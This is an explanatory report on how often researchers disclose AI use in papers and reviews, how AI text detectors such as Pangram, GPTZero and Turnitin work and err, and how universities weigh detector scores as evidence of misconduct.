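| Papers | Where authors disclosed | Period | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers, many journals (He and Bu) | Methods or acknowledgments | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network Open articles (Wolfrath and colleagues) | Acknowledgments | 2022 to early 2025 | 0.2% |
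| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals (Perlis and colleagues) | Required question on a form | 2023 to 2025 | 2.7% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ journals (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Required question on a form | 2024 | 5.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Main text or checklist | 2025 | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Separate section in the paper | 2025 | 64% |

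Where journals ask for disclosure seems to matter a lot. A general instruction on a journal's website is easy to miss, and an author who never reads it can fail to mention AI use without deciding to. A compulsory question on a form at least makes authors choose an answer. This could explain much of the difference between He and Bu's figure and the 5.7% at BMJ journals. When the BMJ authors submitted their papers, fewer than one in 200 papers in He and Bu's sample disclosed anything.

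The gap between the two conferences supports the same conclusion. ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI, while EMNLP let authors mention it in the main text or in a checklist. A separate section also lets authors imitate how others wrote theirs (the 95 identical statements may be an extreme case). But the EMNLP figure covers only accepted papers and the ICLR figure covers every submission, so the two aren't directly comparable.

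The format of BMJ's compulsory question can't fully explain why it produced so few disclosures, although authors could answer "no" with one click and only the editors would see the answer. Machine-learning researchers probably use chatbots more than doctors do, and may think less badly of colleagues who use them. ICLR had also warned authors from the start that it could reject papers for breaking its rules, and its papers came more than a year later than most of BMJ's.

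Disclosure has become more common even where nobody demands it. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined economics working papers, which circulate before journal publication. The share disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in July–October 2026. About four in five of the disclosures he could classify mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, whereas the BMJ disclosures were mainly about writing.

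De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all 152 new papers in two areas of mathematics posted to arXiv in one week of September 2026. In 35% of them, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. In 5% they reported only other uses, such as language editing, in 4% they said they had used none, and 56% had no statement. The 40% with disclosed AI use matches EMNLP's share, although no submission form had asked about it. De Bie also emailed the authors to ask for a statement or suggest improvements to the one they had. He received 33 replies, some AI-generated, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. A polite request from a colleague may work better than a sentence in the instructions for authors, though his sample is too small to be sure.

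### Whether language help counts as concealment

Critics object that studies like He and Bu's treat harmless language help as concealment. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling. Authors who asked a chatbot to fix their English could reasonably believe that this exemption covers them, yet their text could still contain the vocabulary that He and Bu's method detects. He and Bu admit that they can't tell polishing from drafting, and Evanko and Di Natale's detector has the same limit.

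AACR lets authors use AI to revise or translate their own text in abstracts for its 2026 annual meeting, according to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026). AACR (2025) requires a disclosure at the end of the abstract only if AI produced new text or other material. A detector could therefore flag an author who wrote an abstract in Japanese, had a chatbot translate it and, as the rule allows, disclosed nothing.

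The objection probably matters most for authors who don't write in English every day. He and Bu found that AI text grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries. At the AACR journals, authors from those countries were more than twice as likely as others to use AI. He and Bu acknowledge that the word-frequency method may also mistake some of these authors' own style for AI.

Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that journals should stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure because nobody can say where it ends. He compared keeping quiet about AI to hiding a conflict of interest. Where He and Bu had described authors' reluctance to disclose as a cautious approach, Glynn said, "I would describe it as a lie". That is fair to authors who knew they had to disclose, but too harsh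 on those whose journal told them they didn't.

Exemptions for language editing and journals without a disclosure rule can't plausibly explain the whole gap between AI use and disclosure. In He and Bu's data, one of every 40 papers with signs of AI contained a disclosure, so full compliance would require the other 39 to be exempt. Even if 80% were exempt, eight of the 40 should have contained a disclosure. The estimates also miss AI use that leaves no trace in the prose. Fourie found that a detector flagged only about one in seven of the economics papers that disclosed AI use, which makes sense if most of their authors used it for code and data.

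The gap between estimated and disclosed AI use is therefore real, but nobody knows how much of it is dishonest. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,600 researchers in which 74% were unclear about what AI use to disclose. Only 36% kept a record of their use as they worked, which leaves the rest relying on memory. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors did not fully disclose their AI use.

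Some authors hide their AI use. Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI and runs a company that edits academic writing, wrote on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that his company gets more and more requests to remove the signs of AI from a text. He thinks many researchers confuse AI use with plagiarism, and so try to make it undetectable when they could disclose it. Others fear that a single hostile editor or reviewer will reject their paper, a version of the disclosure penalty. He also heard from a researcher who doesn't report AI help with tasks he could have done himself, a standard that would let an expert hand nearly the whole paper to AI and report nothing.

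Staiman also mentions that reporting takes work and that authors may not notice they are using AI built into everyday software. His last explanation is that journals seldom check. ICLR was unusual in trying to check.

### ICLR 2026 enforces its rules

ICLR required authors to disclose AI use both in the paper and on the submission form. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject without review any paper with extensive undisclosed AI use, false claims or invented references. Authors had already submitted by then, so the announcement can't have caused the 64% disclosure rate.

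ICLR used AI text detectors only to decide which papers to look at. Area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee a group of papers, then checked the flagged papers, and ICLR promised to act only if they found concrete evidence. Such evidence of undisclosed use seems hard to find unless a chatbot's remark was left in the text, since a detector score didn't count and polished prose isn't proof. An invented reference is much easier to establish, because anyone can search for the paper and fail to find it.

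ICLR (2026) reported rejecting 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for breaking its rules on procedure or content. It gave no breakdown, but said the share was higher than in earlier years partly because of invented references. It also said it had enforced its AI policies largely by looking for such references and for AI-written reviews. It did not mention rejecting any paper solely for undisclosed AI use.

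Even checking references took a lot of work. ICLR's software extracted each reference and searched for it in bibliographic databases and on the web. It often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and then program chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference, and authors could appeal.

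In terms of the earlier model, ICLR set a high sanction, F, for both offences, but it raised the chance of being caught, p, mainly for invented references. An author who expects these checks has a strong reason to look up every citation, but hardly any more reason than before to disclose using a chatbot, because undisclosed AI use is very unlikely to be caught in a paper with accurate references. The checks may even remove some of the best evidence of undisclosed use, because careful authors fix the mistakes that would have given them away.

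ACL, another conference on language technology, dealt with the same problem without having to determine whether AI was involved. Its organizers found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted for 2026. ACL rejected them all after human experts confirmed the errors, and said the rule applied whether a person or a language model had made up the reference. Authors could resubmit through the normal process.

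ICLR's disclosure rule also covered reviewers, and many of them seem to have ignored it. Plagiarism Today reported that a detector had classed 21% of the conference's reviews as entirely AI-written. ICLR had more than 75,000 reviews to check, so it ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely AI-written. It asked them to treat this as one sign of a poor review, like unusual brevity, because it did not want to punish reviewers who had only used AI to write up their own sound judgment. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews will lose their place in the reviewer pool for future conferences.

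## How AI text detectors work and how often they err

ICLR treated its detectors' results with caution, and earlier detectors warranted much more caution. The best current detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote alone, but they are far less reliable on text that a person wrote and AI then edited.

### Measuring how predictable the words are

A chatbot writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually picking one of the likelier ones. A detector can run a finished text through a language model to get the same kind of estimate for each word the writer chose. It combines these probabilities into a score called perplexity, which is one divided by their geometric mean. If four words each have a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one of them instead has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 5.3. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the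 text, so the detector flags anything below a chosen cutoff.

People also tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones. Detector makers use the term "burstiness" for this variation in perplexity across a text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) notes that the original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, used both perplexity and burstiness.

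This method can fail because plenty of human writing is predictable. Perplexity detectors flag the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, for example, because language models saw it in training and can easily predict its words. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested two free detectors that use subtler versions of the idea. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of each word with the probabilities of other words that a model could have used in its place. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two related models assign to words.

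### Training a classifier on paired texts

Pangram, another commercial detector, doesn't measure perplexity. Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram Labs trained a neural network to tell human and AI text apart from examples, in five steps:

1. They collected about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and set aside 4 million of them for testing.
2. For each human text in a starting set, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. The mirror of a four-star restaurant review, for instance, is another four-star review of that restaurant. This keeps the network from using subject or length as a shortcut.
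3. They trained the network on these pairs until it stopped improving. Adding more pairs at random did not get its accuracy above 98%.
4. They ran the network on the rest of the human documents and picked out texts that it wrongly flagged, up to 10,000 of each kind.
5. They had a language model write mirrors of those texts too, added both to the training set and trained the network again. They repeated the last two steps for as long as the results improved.

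Retraining the network on its mistakes works so well because most human documents are easy to classify, and training on them improves the network very little. Retraining cut the false positive rate on held-out test documents from 2.29% to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The company measured this itself, on the kinds of text it had trained on, and more than half of its human documents were reviews of products and businesses. It had only about 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for the retraining step, but the false positive rate for student writing also fell, from 0.75% to 0.04%.

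A trained classifier can also do badly on AI models it hasn't seen. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on peer reviews, leaving one AI model out of the training each time, and the results depended heavily on which model they left out. With one model left out, the classifier missed about one in eight of that model's reviews. With another, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the human reviews that the model had only polished. By contrast, Emi and Spero report that Pangram caught at least 99.6% of text from seven models it hadn't seen.

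Outsiders can't always tell which method a commercial product uses. Saha and colleagues describe today's GPTZero as a trained neural classifier, while the research group Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Neither method produces evidence that anyone else can check. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, whereas an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score.

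### The early failures

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. According to a review article, *Reimagining pharmacology education*, the detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Turnitin, known for its plagiarism checker, launched a detector that it said caught 97% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text. It later admitted that the false positive rate could be up to four times higher in some cases.

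The most influential criticism of detectors is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays (19.8%), and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

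Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which are easier to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test the explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

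The study was small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Besides first language, the two groups of writers differed in age and answered different questions. But the vocabulary experiment changed only the wording, so it is good evidence that those detectors penalized plain English.

### Non-native writers in later tests

The best commercial detectors no longer seem to make this mistake. Emi and Spero found that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of its training data, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates learning English at Asian universities. They also report that an updated GPTZero still flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, though that figure comes from a competitor and is now old. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin said it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts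 below its 300-word minimum.

Better evidence comes from researchers who don't sell a detector. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays. ChatGPT came out one day before the deadline for the 2022 applications, so almost any flag on essays from 2020 to 2022 must be a mistake. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of the applicants from those years, and Pangram for 0.3%. The rates were no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But most applicants to this selective program probably wrote better English than the average TOEFL candidate.

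Even a detector that makes equally few mistakes about international and domestic applicants can flag many more of the international ones, because more of them use AI. In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, although the program banned AI. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero's "AI" label also covers text that a person wrote and AI then rewrote. Someone who drafted an essay in awkward English and asked a chatbot to rewrite it would therefore get the same label as someone who had a chatbot write the whole essay from a one-line request. That broad label affects international applicants more, because they need more help with English.

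Some free detectors are still very unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers and on the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method that ranks how predictable each word is. Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32%, but cut that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. The study has no native-speaking authors for comparison, so it can't show bias against non-native ones, but it does show that copy editing can change whether a detector flags a manuscript.

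The 100% figure also depends partly on where the cutoff is set. Park and colleagues used the detectors without adjusting them, and LogLikelihood, the simplest measure of predictability, flagged 99.8% of the manuscripts. Saha and colleagues set the cutoff for the same method so that it flagged none of a sample of old peer reviews. It then flagged no human reviews in the main test, but it caught fewer than half of the AI reviews from newer models. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

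### How often current detectors err

The broadest independent comparison of detectors is Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, in six genres: news, blogs, novels, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. They had four AI models each write a counterpart to every passage, matched in content and length. They then tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on GPT-2's output.

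Each detector gives a text a score between 0 and 1, and the user decides how high the score must be for the text to count as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas first chose the cutoff that worked best for each detector in each genre, then tried the same cutoffs for all of them. The table shows the range of results across genres and AI models at the best cutoffs, and the results at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Detector | Human text flagged, best cutoffs | AI text missed, best cutoffs | Human text flagged, cutoff 0.5 | AI text missed, cutoff 0.5 |
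|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The best cutoffs make the detectors look more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas used the same passages to choose the cutoffs and to test the detectors. Pangram's best cutoff ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and no teacher would know to switch between them. Using a single cutoff hurts Originality.ai most. At 0.5 it rarely flagged human writing but missed 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa missed little AI text at that cutoff, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

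GPTZero objected that the researchers had used the wrong score from its software, one that averages the results for single sentences. It reran the test with a newer version and reported that its software caught 99.3% of the AI text and Pangram caught 98.9%, each with one false positive in 1,992 human passages. A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the objection seems fair, and the two products' results are too close to matter much to someone choosing between them.

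RoBERTa's results are also odd because Chambers and Kelley ran what appears to be the same detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged only 1.7% of them. Genre alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so one of the teams may have misread the detector's output. This uncertainty weakens Chambers and Kelley's main finding, that the detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. Autistic writers may well face more false accusations, but a small difference on a detector from 2019 is weak evidence about current products.

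All of these detectors do worse on short texts. On restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%, and Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short to judge.

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors against newer AI models. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. For the AI sample, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short, plain requests. They wrote another 297 after seeing five passages by one of the 99 writers each time and being told to imitate that writer's style.

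| Detector | Human text flagged | Plainly prompted AI text missed | Style-imitating AI text missed | Style-imitating scientific text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Zero errors in 495 passages doesn't rule out a small error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a test of that size. Each author also contributed several passages, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The authors were accomplished writers, so the result may not apply to first-year students.

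Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, which gave it a false positive rate of 10% on that genre. In the earlier comparison, its rate on novels was only 0.25%. The product had changed since then, and Epoch AI tested different stories and used the default setting. An error rate measured for one version of a detector on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another version or kind of text.

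Scientific prose is probably hard for detectors because so much of it follows a common template. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientists, though the sample was only 33 passages. GPTZero and Pangram label text they judge to be partly AI as "mixed". Epoch AI counted that label as a miss because AI had written the whole passage. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitated text from 10% to 6%. Editing also lowers detection rates, by amounts that vary a lot between detectors.

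Experienced readers are much worse than software at detecting AI text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of up to 100 essays. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study treated GPTZero's verdicts as the right answers, so the officers' true accuracy could be slightly different. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

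Detectors are also cheap. At the average prices that Jabarian and Imas report, checking 10,000 texts would cost roughly $230 with Pangram and $570 with GPTZero. But a tool that correctly classifies 99% of purely human and purely AI texts may not help much if most of the texts an institution receives mix human and AI writing.

### Text that people and AI wrote together

Saha and colleagues cite data showing that nearly two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change text the user supplies. To see how detectors handle such text, they built a collection of 50,156 peer reviews. It starts with 3,499 reviews from machine-learning and language-technology conferences held in 2017 or earlier. AI models produced other versions with varying amounts of human input. In some, a model polished a human review for grammar, flow and clarity without seeing the paper. In others, a model expanded a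 person's main points into a full review, or wrote one from only the paper and the conference's guidelines.

The researchers ran five detectors on the collection: Pangram, GPTZero, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and LogLikelihood. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labeled texts in the more varied and difficult part of the collection "AI".

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
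|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1% |
| A person wrote it and AI polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| AI expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| AI wrote it from the paper and guidelines | 97% | 96% |

Pangram and GPTZero each gave the full "AI" label to only about 3% of the polished reviews, but they disagreed sharply about the rest. Pangram labeled 75% "human" and about 22% "mixed", while GPTZero labeled only 10.5% "human" and about 86% "mixed". Both answers are defensible, because a person supplied all the ideas in these reviews and a machine chose many of the words. The free detectors did no better. The best of them, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 4.6% of the polished reviews and caught only about 70% of the reviews written entirely by AI.

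The risk also depends on which chatbot the writer used. Pangram gave its "AI" label to 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but to 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, a Chinese model. Grammarly's corrections were safer. When the researchers accepted all its suggestions on 100 human reviews, Pangram labeled 89 of the reviews "human", 11 "mixed" and none "AI". Translation was riskier than Grammarly. When the researchers used ordinary translation software to translate human reviews into another language and back, Pangram labeled at least 1% of them "AI", and 4.5% in one test.

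These reviews averaged about 350 words, so the 3% figure shouldn't be applied to a whole paper. If a detector's errors on different parts of a paper were independent, it would almost never wrongly flag most of the paper. But the parts share one author's style, and if that style causes an error in one part, it may cause errors in many others. Saha and colleagues say their data can't settle this.

Other tests of edited text gave similar results. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), which used 14,700 texts, found that detectors often flagged writing that AI had polished only very slightly. The detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) made no mistakes on the purely human reviews from the collection above but frequently labeled the polished ones "AI". In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, scores from the detector ZeroGPT rose with the amount of AI help, from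 6.5% for human text to 20% after light editing, 43% after heavy editing and 92.5% for text written entirely by AI. The score does reflect AI use, but people can easily misread 43% as the chance that a student cheated.

Detection is difficult partly because AI editing leaves a less regular trace than AI writing, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). Some habits still show, such as the word "notably", which appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. But many people use that word too, so its presence doesn't prove that AI edited a particular essay.

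Developers are trying to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how much AI changed. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then multiplies the share of the text that AI edited by how heavily it edited those parts to get an overall score. Suppose AI lightly edited 80% of one essay, at an intensity of 0.25, and completely rewrote 20% of another, at an intensity of 1. Both essays score 0.2. The scores for individual words could show a teacher which passages AI rewrote, but not whether those passages contain the argument or just the introduction.

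The middle category, "mixed", is also the least dependable with real applicants. It best describes how many people now write, but it is also the label most often wrongly given to people who used no AI. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when they accepted its less confident verdicts and counted "mixed" as AI. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when they counted "mixed" as AI.

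Writers may not know whether a model has only polished their text or also added to its content. Saha and colleagues found that a model asked only to polish a review sometimes added new points, especially when it was given the paper or a generous word limit. In one case it added a request for further experiments and complaints about the notation. Pangram labeled roughly 20% of reviews polished this way as "AI". A reviewer who didn't reread the result could submit criticisms they had never thought of while truthfully saying they had asked only for help with the wording.

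### What a correct flag leaves open

Even when a detector correctly flags a review, whether the reviewer did anything wrong depends on the conference. ICML's 2025 rules banned any use of language models in reviewing, while ICLR's 2026 rules let reviewers use them to polish their own work. If a detector flags 3% of polished reviews, the reviewers it flags did nothing wrong under ICLR's rules. Every polished review broke ICML's rules, but Pangram labels three-quarters of them "human".

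A detector analyzes only the text, so a flag can't show whether the writer disclosed AI use on a form that only editors see.

How much the AI contributed is even harder to judge. If a reviewer reads a paper closely, writes down its main flaws and has AI turn the notes into prose, a detector will almost certainly label the review "AI". The label is right about the prose, but the judgment the conference wanted came from the reviewer.

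## From a detector score to an accusation

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that the student used AI. That likelihood depends on how common AI use is among students, as well as on the detector's error rates.

### How many flagged writers are innocent

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1,000 of the essays, the detector flags 900 of those and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 90 of the 990 flagged writers (9%) are innocent. If AI wrote only 100, the same detector flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so 99 of the 189 flagged writers (52%) are innocent.

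In general, with base rate b, false positive rate f and a share c of AI texts caught:

innocent share of flagged writers = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb)

| False positive rate | Innocent if AI wrote 10% of essays | Innocent if AI wrote 1% of essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 990 (9%) | 99 of 189 (52%) |
| 0.6% | 54 of 954 (6%) | 59 of 149 (40%) |
| 0.01% | about 1 of 901 (0.1%) | about 1 of 91 (1%) |

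At a false positive rate of 0.01% the problem nearly disappears, but it takes a very large test to show that a detector is that good. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would do the same about 5% of the time (0.994^495). The result therefore makes rates above 0.6% unlikely without ruling out any lower rate. As a rule of thumb, a test of n human texts with no errors puts the upper limit at about 3/n, so supporting a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 texts with no mistakes. The true rates may well be far below 0.6%, but a university relying on the Epoch AI test alone can't tell whether its 10,000 essays will produce one false flag or more than 50.

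The base rate is usually even harder to estimate. Suppose AI wrote 2% of 10,000 essays, roughly the share the British poll suggested for 2025. A detector that caught 90% of those essays and had a 1% false positive rate would flag 278 writers, of whom 98 (35%) would be innocent. As more students hand in AI-written essays, a flag is more likely to be correct.

A teacher can also raise the base rate by scanning only suspicious essays. If AI wrote half of 100 suspicious essays, the same detector would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag an average of 0.5, so only about 1% of flags would be wrong. This calculation assumes that the teacher's and the detector's mistakes are unrelated, but plain, formulaic prose may mislead both. The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* notes that scanning selectively may feel less like surveillance, while scanning everyone protects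 students from a teacher's biases.

At a 1% false positive rate, an honest student who writes 40 essays for a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. False flags would then be concentrated on fewer students, and a panel could easily mistake a student's second flag for confirmation of the first.

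### Choosing the tolerated error first

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a cap on the false positive rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's cutoff to meet that cap and compares how much AI text each detector misses. This makes the comparison fair, since a score of 0.5 means something different in every product.

The table shows the share of AI text that Jabarian and Imas found each detector missed under three caps. The ranges cover the four AI models they used.

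| Detector | Cap of 1% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.05% to 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 1% to 2% |
| Originality.ai | 0.4% to 14% | 0.8% to 23% | 7% to 51% |
| GPTZero | 0.2% to 3% | 100% | 100% |

GPTZero's collapse came from about 0.7% of the human passages, which it scored so high that any cutoff that cleared them also cleared the AI text. Its false positive rate could fall below 0.7% only if it flagged nothing. GPTZero objects that the researchers took the wrong score from its software, so this may not hold for the product a teacher would use.

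The sample is too small to test the strictest cap reliably. With 1,992 human passages, one false positive is a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram and Originality.ai each made one. The passages also included no student essays, so a university would need to set its cutoff using its own students' writing, ideally from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas favor a conservative cap in education, partly because it would usually spare students who only used a tool like Grammarly. They accept that more AI-written work would get through.

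A cap on the false positive rate limits how many honest students the detector flags, but not the share of flagged students who are honest. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, a detector that caught all AI text with a 0.5% false positive rate would flag about 50 innocent writers and 100 guilty ones. For a detector that catches 90% of AI text, keeping innocent students to 1% of those flagged requires a false positive rate of about 0.1% when AI wrote a tenth of the essays, and about 0.01% when it wrote a hundredth. So a dean who wants to promise that hardly any accused student is innocent needs an estimate of how many essays AI wrote, as well as a cap.

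### Whether a score can count as evidence

Using a score against a student makes sense only if the score is accurate, the student can answer it, the panel understands it, and the punishment fits how certain the panel can be.

Accuracy used to be the weakest of these conditions. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) still argues mainly from old results, such as the 61% of TOEFL essays that seven early detectors flagged. *AI Detection and Accountability*, a chapter from a training course for teachers in Idaho, points out that later research, particularly on Turnitin, has not found the same bias in text that people wrote alone. It is now fairly safe to assume that the best current detectors are accurate, on average, on essays written entirely by people. But a panel judges one student, whose style may be a kind that the detector gets wrong. Many students also let software correct their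 grammar, and detectors are worst at judging essays edited this way.

A student also has very little evidence for contesting an AI score because, as Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* notes, the score comes with no source text to compare, unlike a plagiarism report. Mark Bassett, whose 2026 paper the Idaho chapter describes, concludes that such black boxes have no place in a fair process. One reply is that a professor's feeling that an essay "doesn't sound like" the student is just as hard to inspect, and panels have always listened to professors, but a professor can at least answer questions. Students who kept their drafts can defend themselves without disputing the score, but they then have to prove their innocence when the burden of proof should be on the university. Bassett's objection seems decisive against convicting anyone on a score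 alone, but much weaker against using a score as a reason to ask questions.

Panels can easily misread a detector score. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that if the tool reports 40%, it is 98% confident that AI generated 40% of the text. A score of 100% therefore means that the tool flagged the whole essay, not that AI use is certain. A panel might also take "98% confident" to mean that the student has a 2% chance of being innocent. That chance depends on how many students used AI, which Turnitin can't determine from one essay. Training could fix much of this if panel members received it before they saw the score.

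Universities commonly ask whether misconduct is more likely than not before punishing a student. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, a flag alone meets that standard if AI wrote 10% of the essays, because 91% of flagged writers are guilty. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, 48% of flagged writers are guilty, and a flag alone falls just short. A student could fairly object to a verdict that depends on how many classmates cheated. The best answer is to require evidence about that particular student, and more of it for expulsion than for a warning.

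Light punishments are also risky because they can tempt teachers to skip the formal process. The Eyeopener (2026), a student newspaper at Toronto Metropolitan University, reported that the ombudsperson found some instructors had penalized students without telling the academic integrity office about their suspicions. Those cases never reached a panel, which might have misunderstood the score but could also have corrected it.

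### What universities decided

Turnitin switched on its AI detector in April 2023, and Vanderbilt disabled it that August. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) says customers got less than 24 hours' notice, could not turn the feature off at first, and were not told in detail how it worked. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so the claimed 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 false flags. The university also cited bias against non-native writers and the privacy risk of sending student work to other detection companies. Baylor University's *Turnitin AI Expiration* announced that the university, after consulting its Honor Council among others, would let the feature lapse at the end of 2023 because too much about the tool's accuracy was uncertain.

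Universities that withdrew later gave a wider range of reasons. The University of Waterloo stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, as announced in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*. Its own testers had more than once seen the tool rate human text as 100% AI, and the university thought the price in US dollars was too high for what it got. Waterloo also claimed that no product can effectively identify AI text, but recent tests cast doubt on this, at least for essays written entirely by AI. The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detection software in October 2025 and chose to concentrate on teaching students about AI and redesigning assessments, according to Nozulela's *UCT drops use of AI detection software* (2025). In Australia, Curtin University disabled Turnitin's detector on all its campuses from January 2026, according to its *Update on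 Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025).

The University of New England, also in Australia, had the most interesting reason for turning the tool off, which it did in February 2026. It now sorts student work into learning tasks, where AI use is unrestricted, and assurance tasks, which students complete under controlled conditions. Neither kind needs a detector, so the decision would make sense even if detectors never made mistakes.

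In 2026 several universities also had complaints about Turnitin as a supplier:

- Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) ended access to Turnitin altogether and recommended assignments in stages and a mix of oral and written work.
- Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) says the university did not renew its AI detection contract, on legal advice, because the terms had changed.
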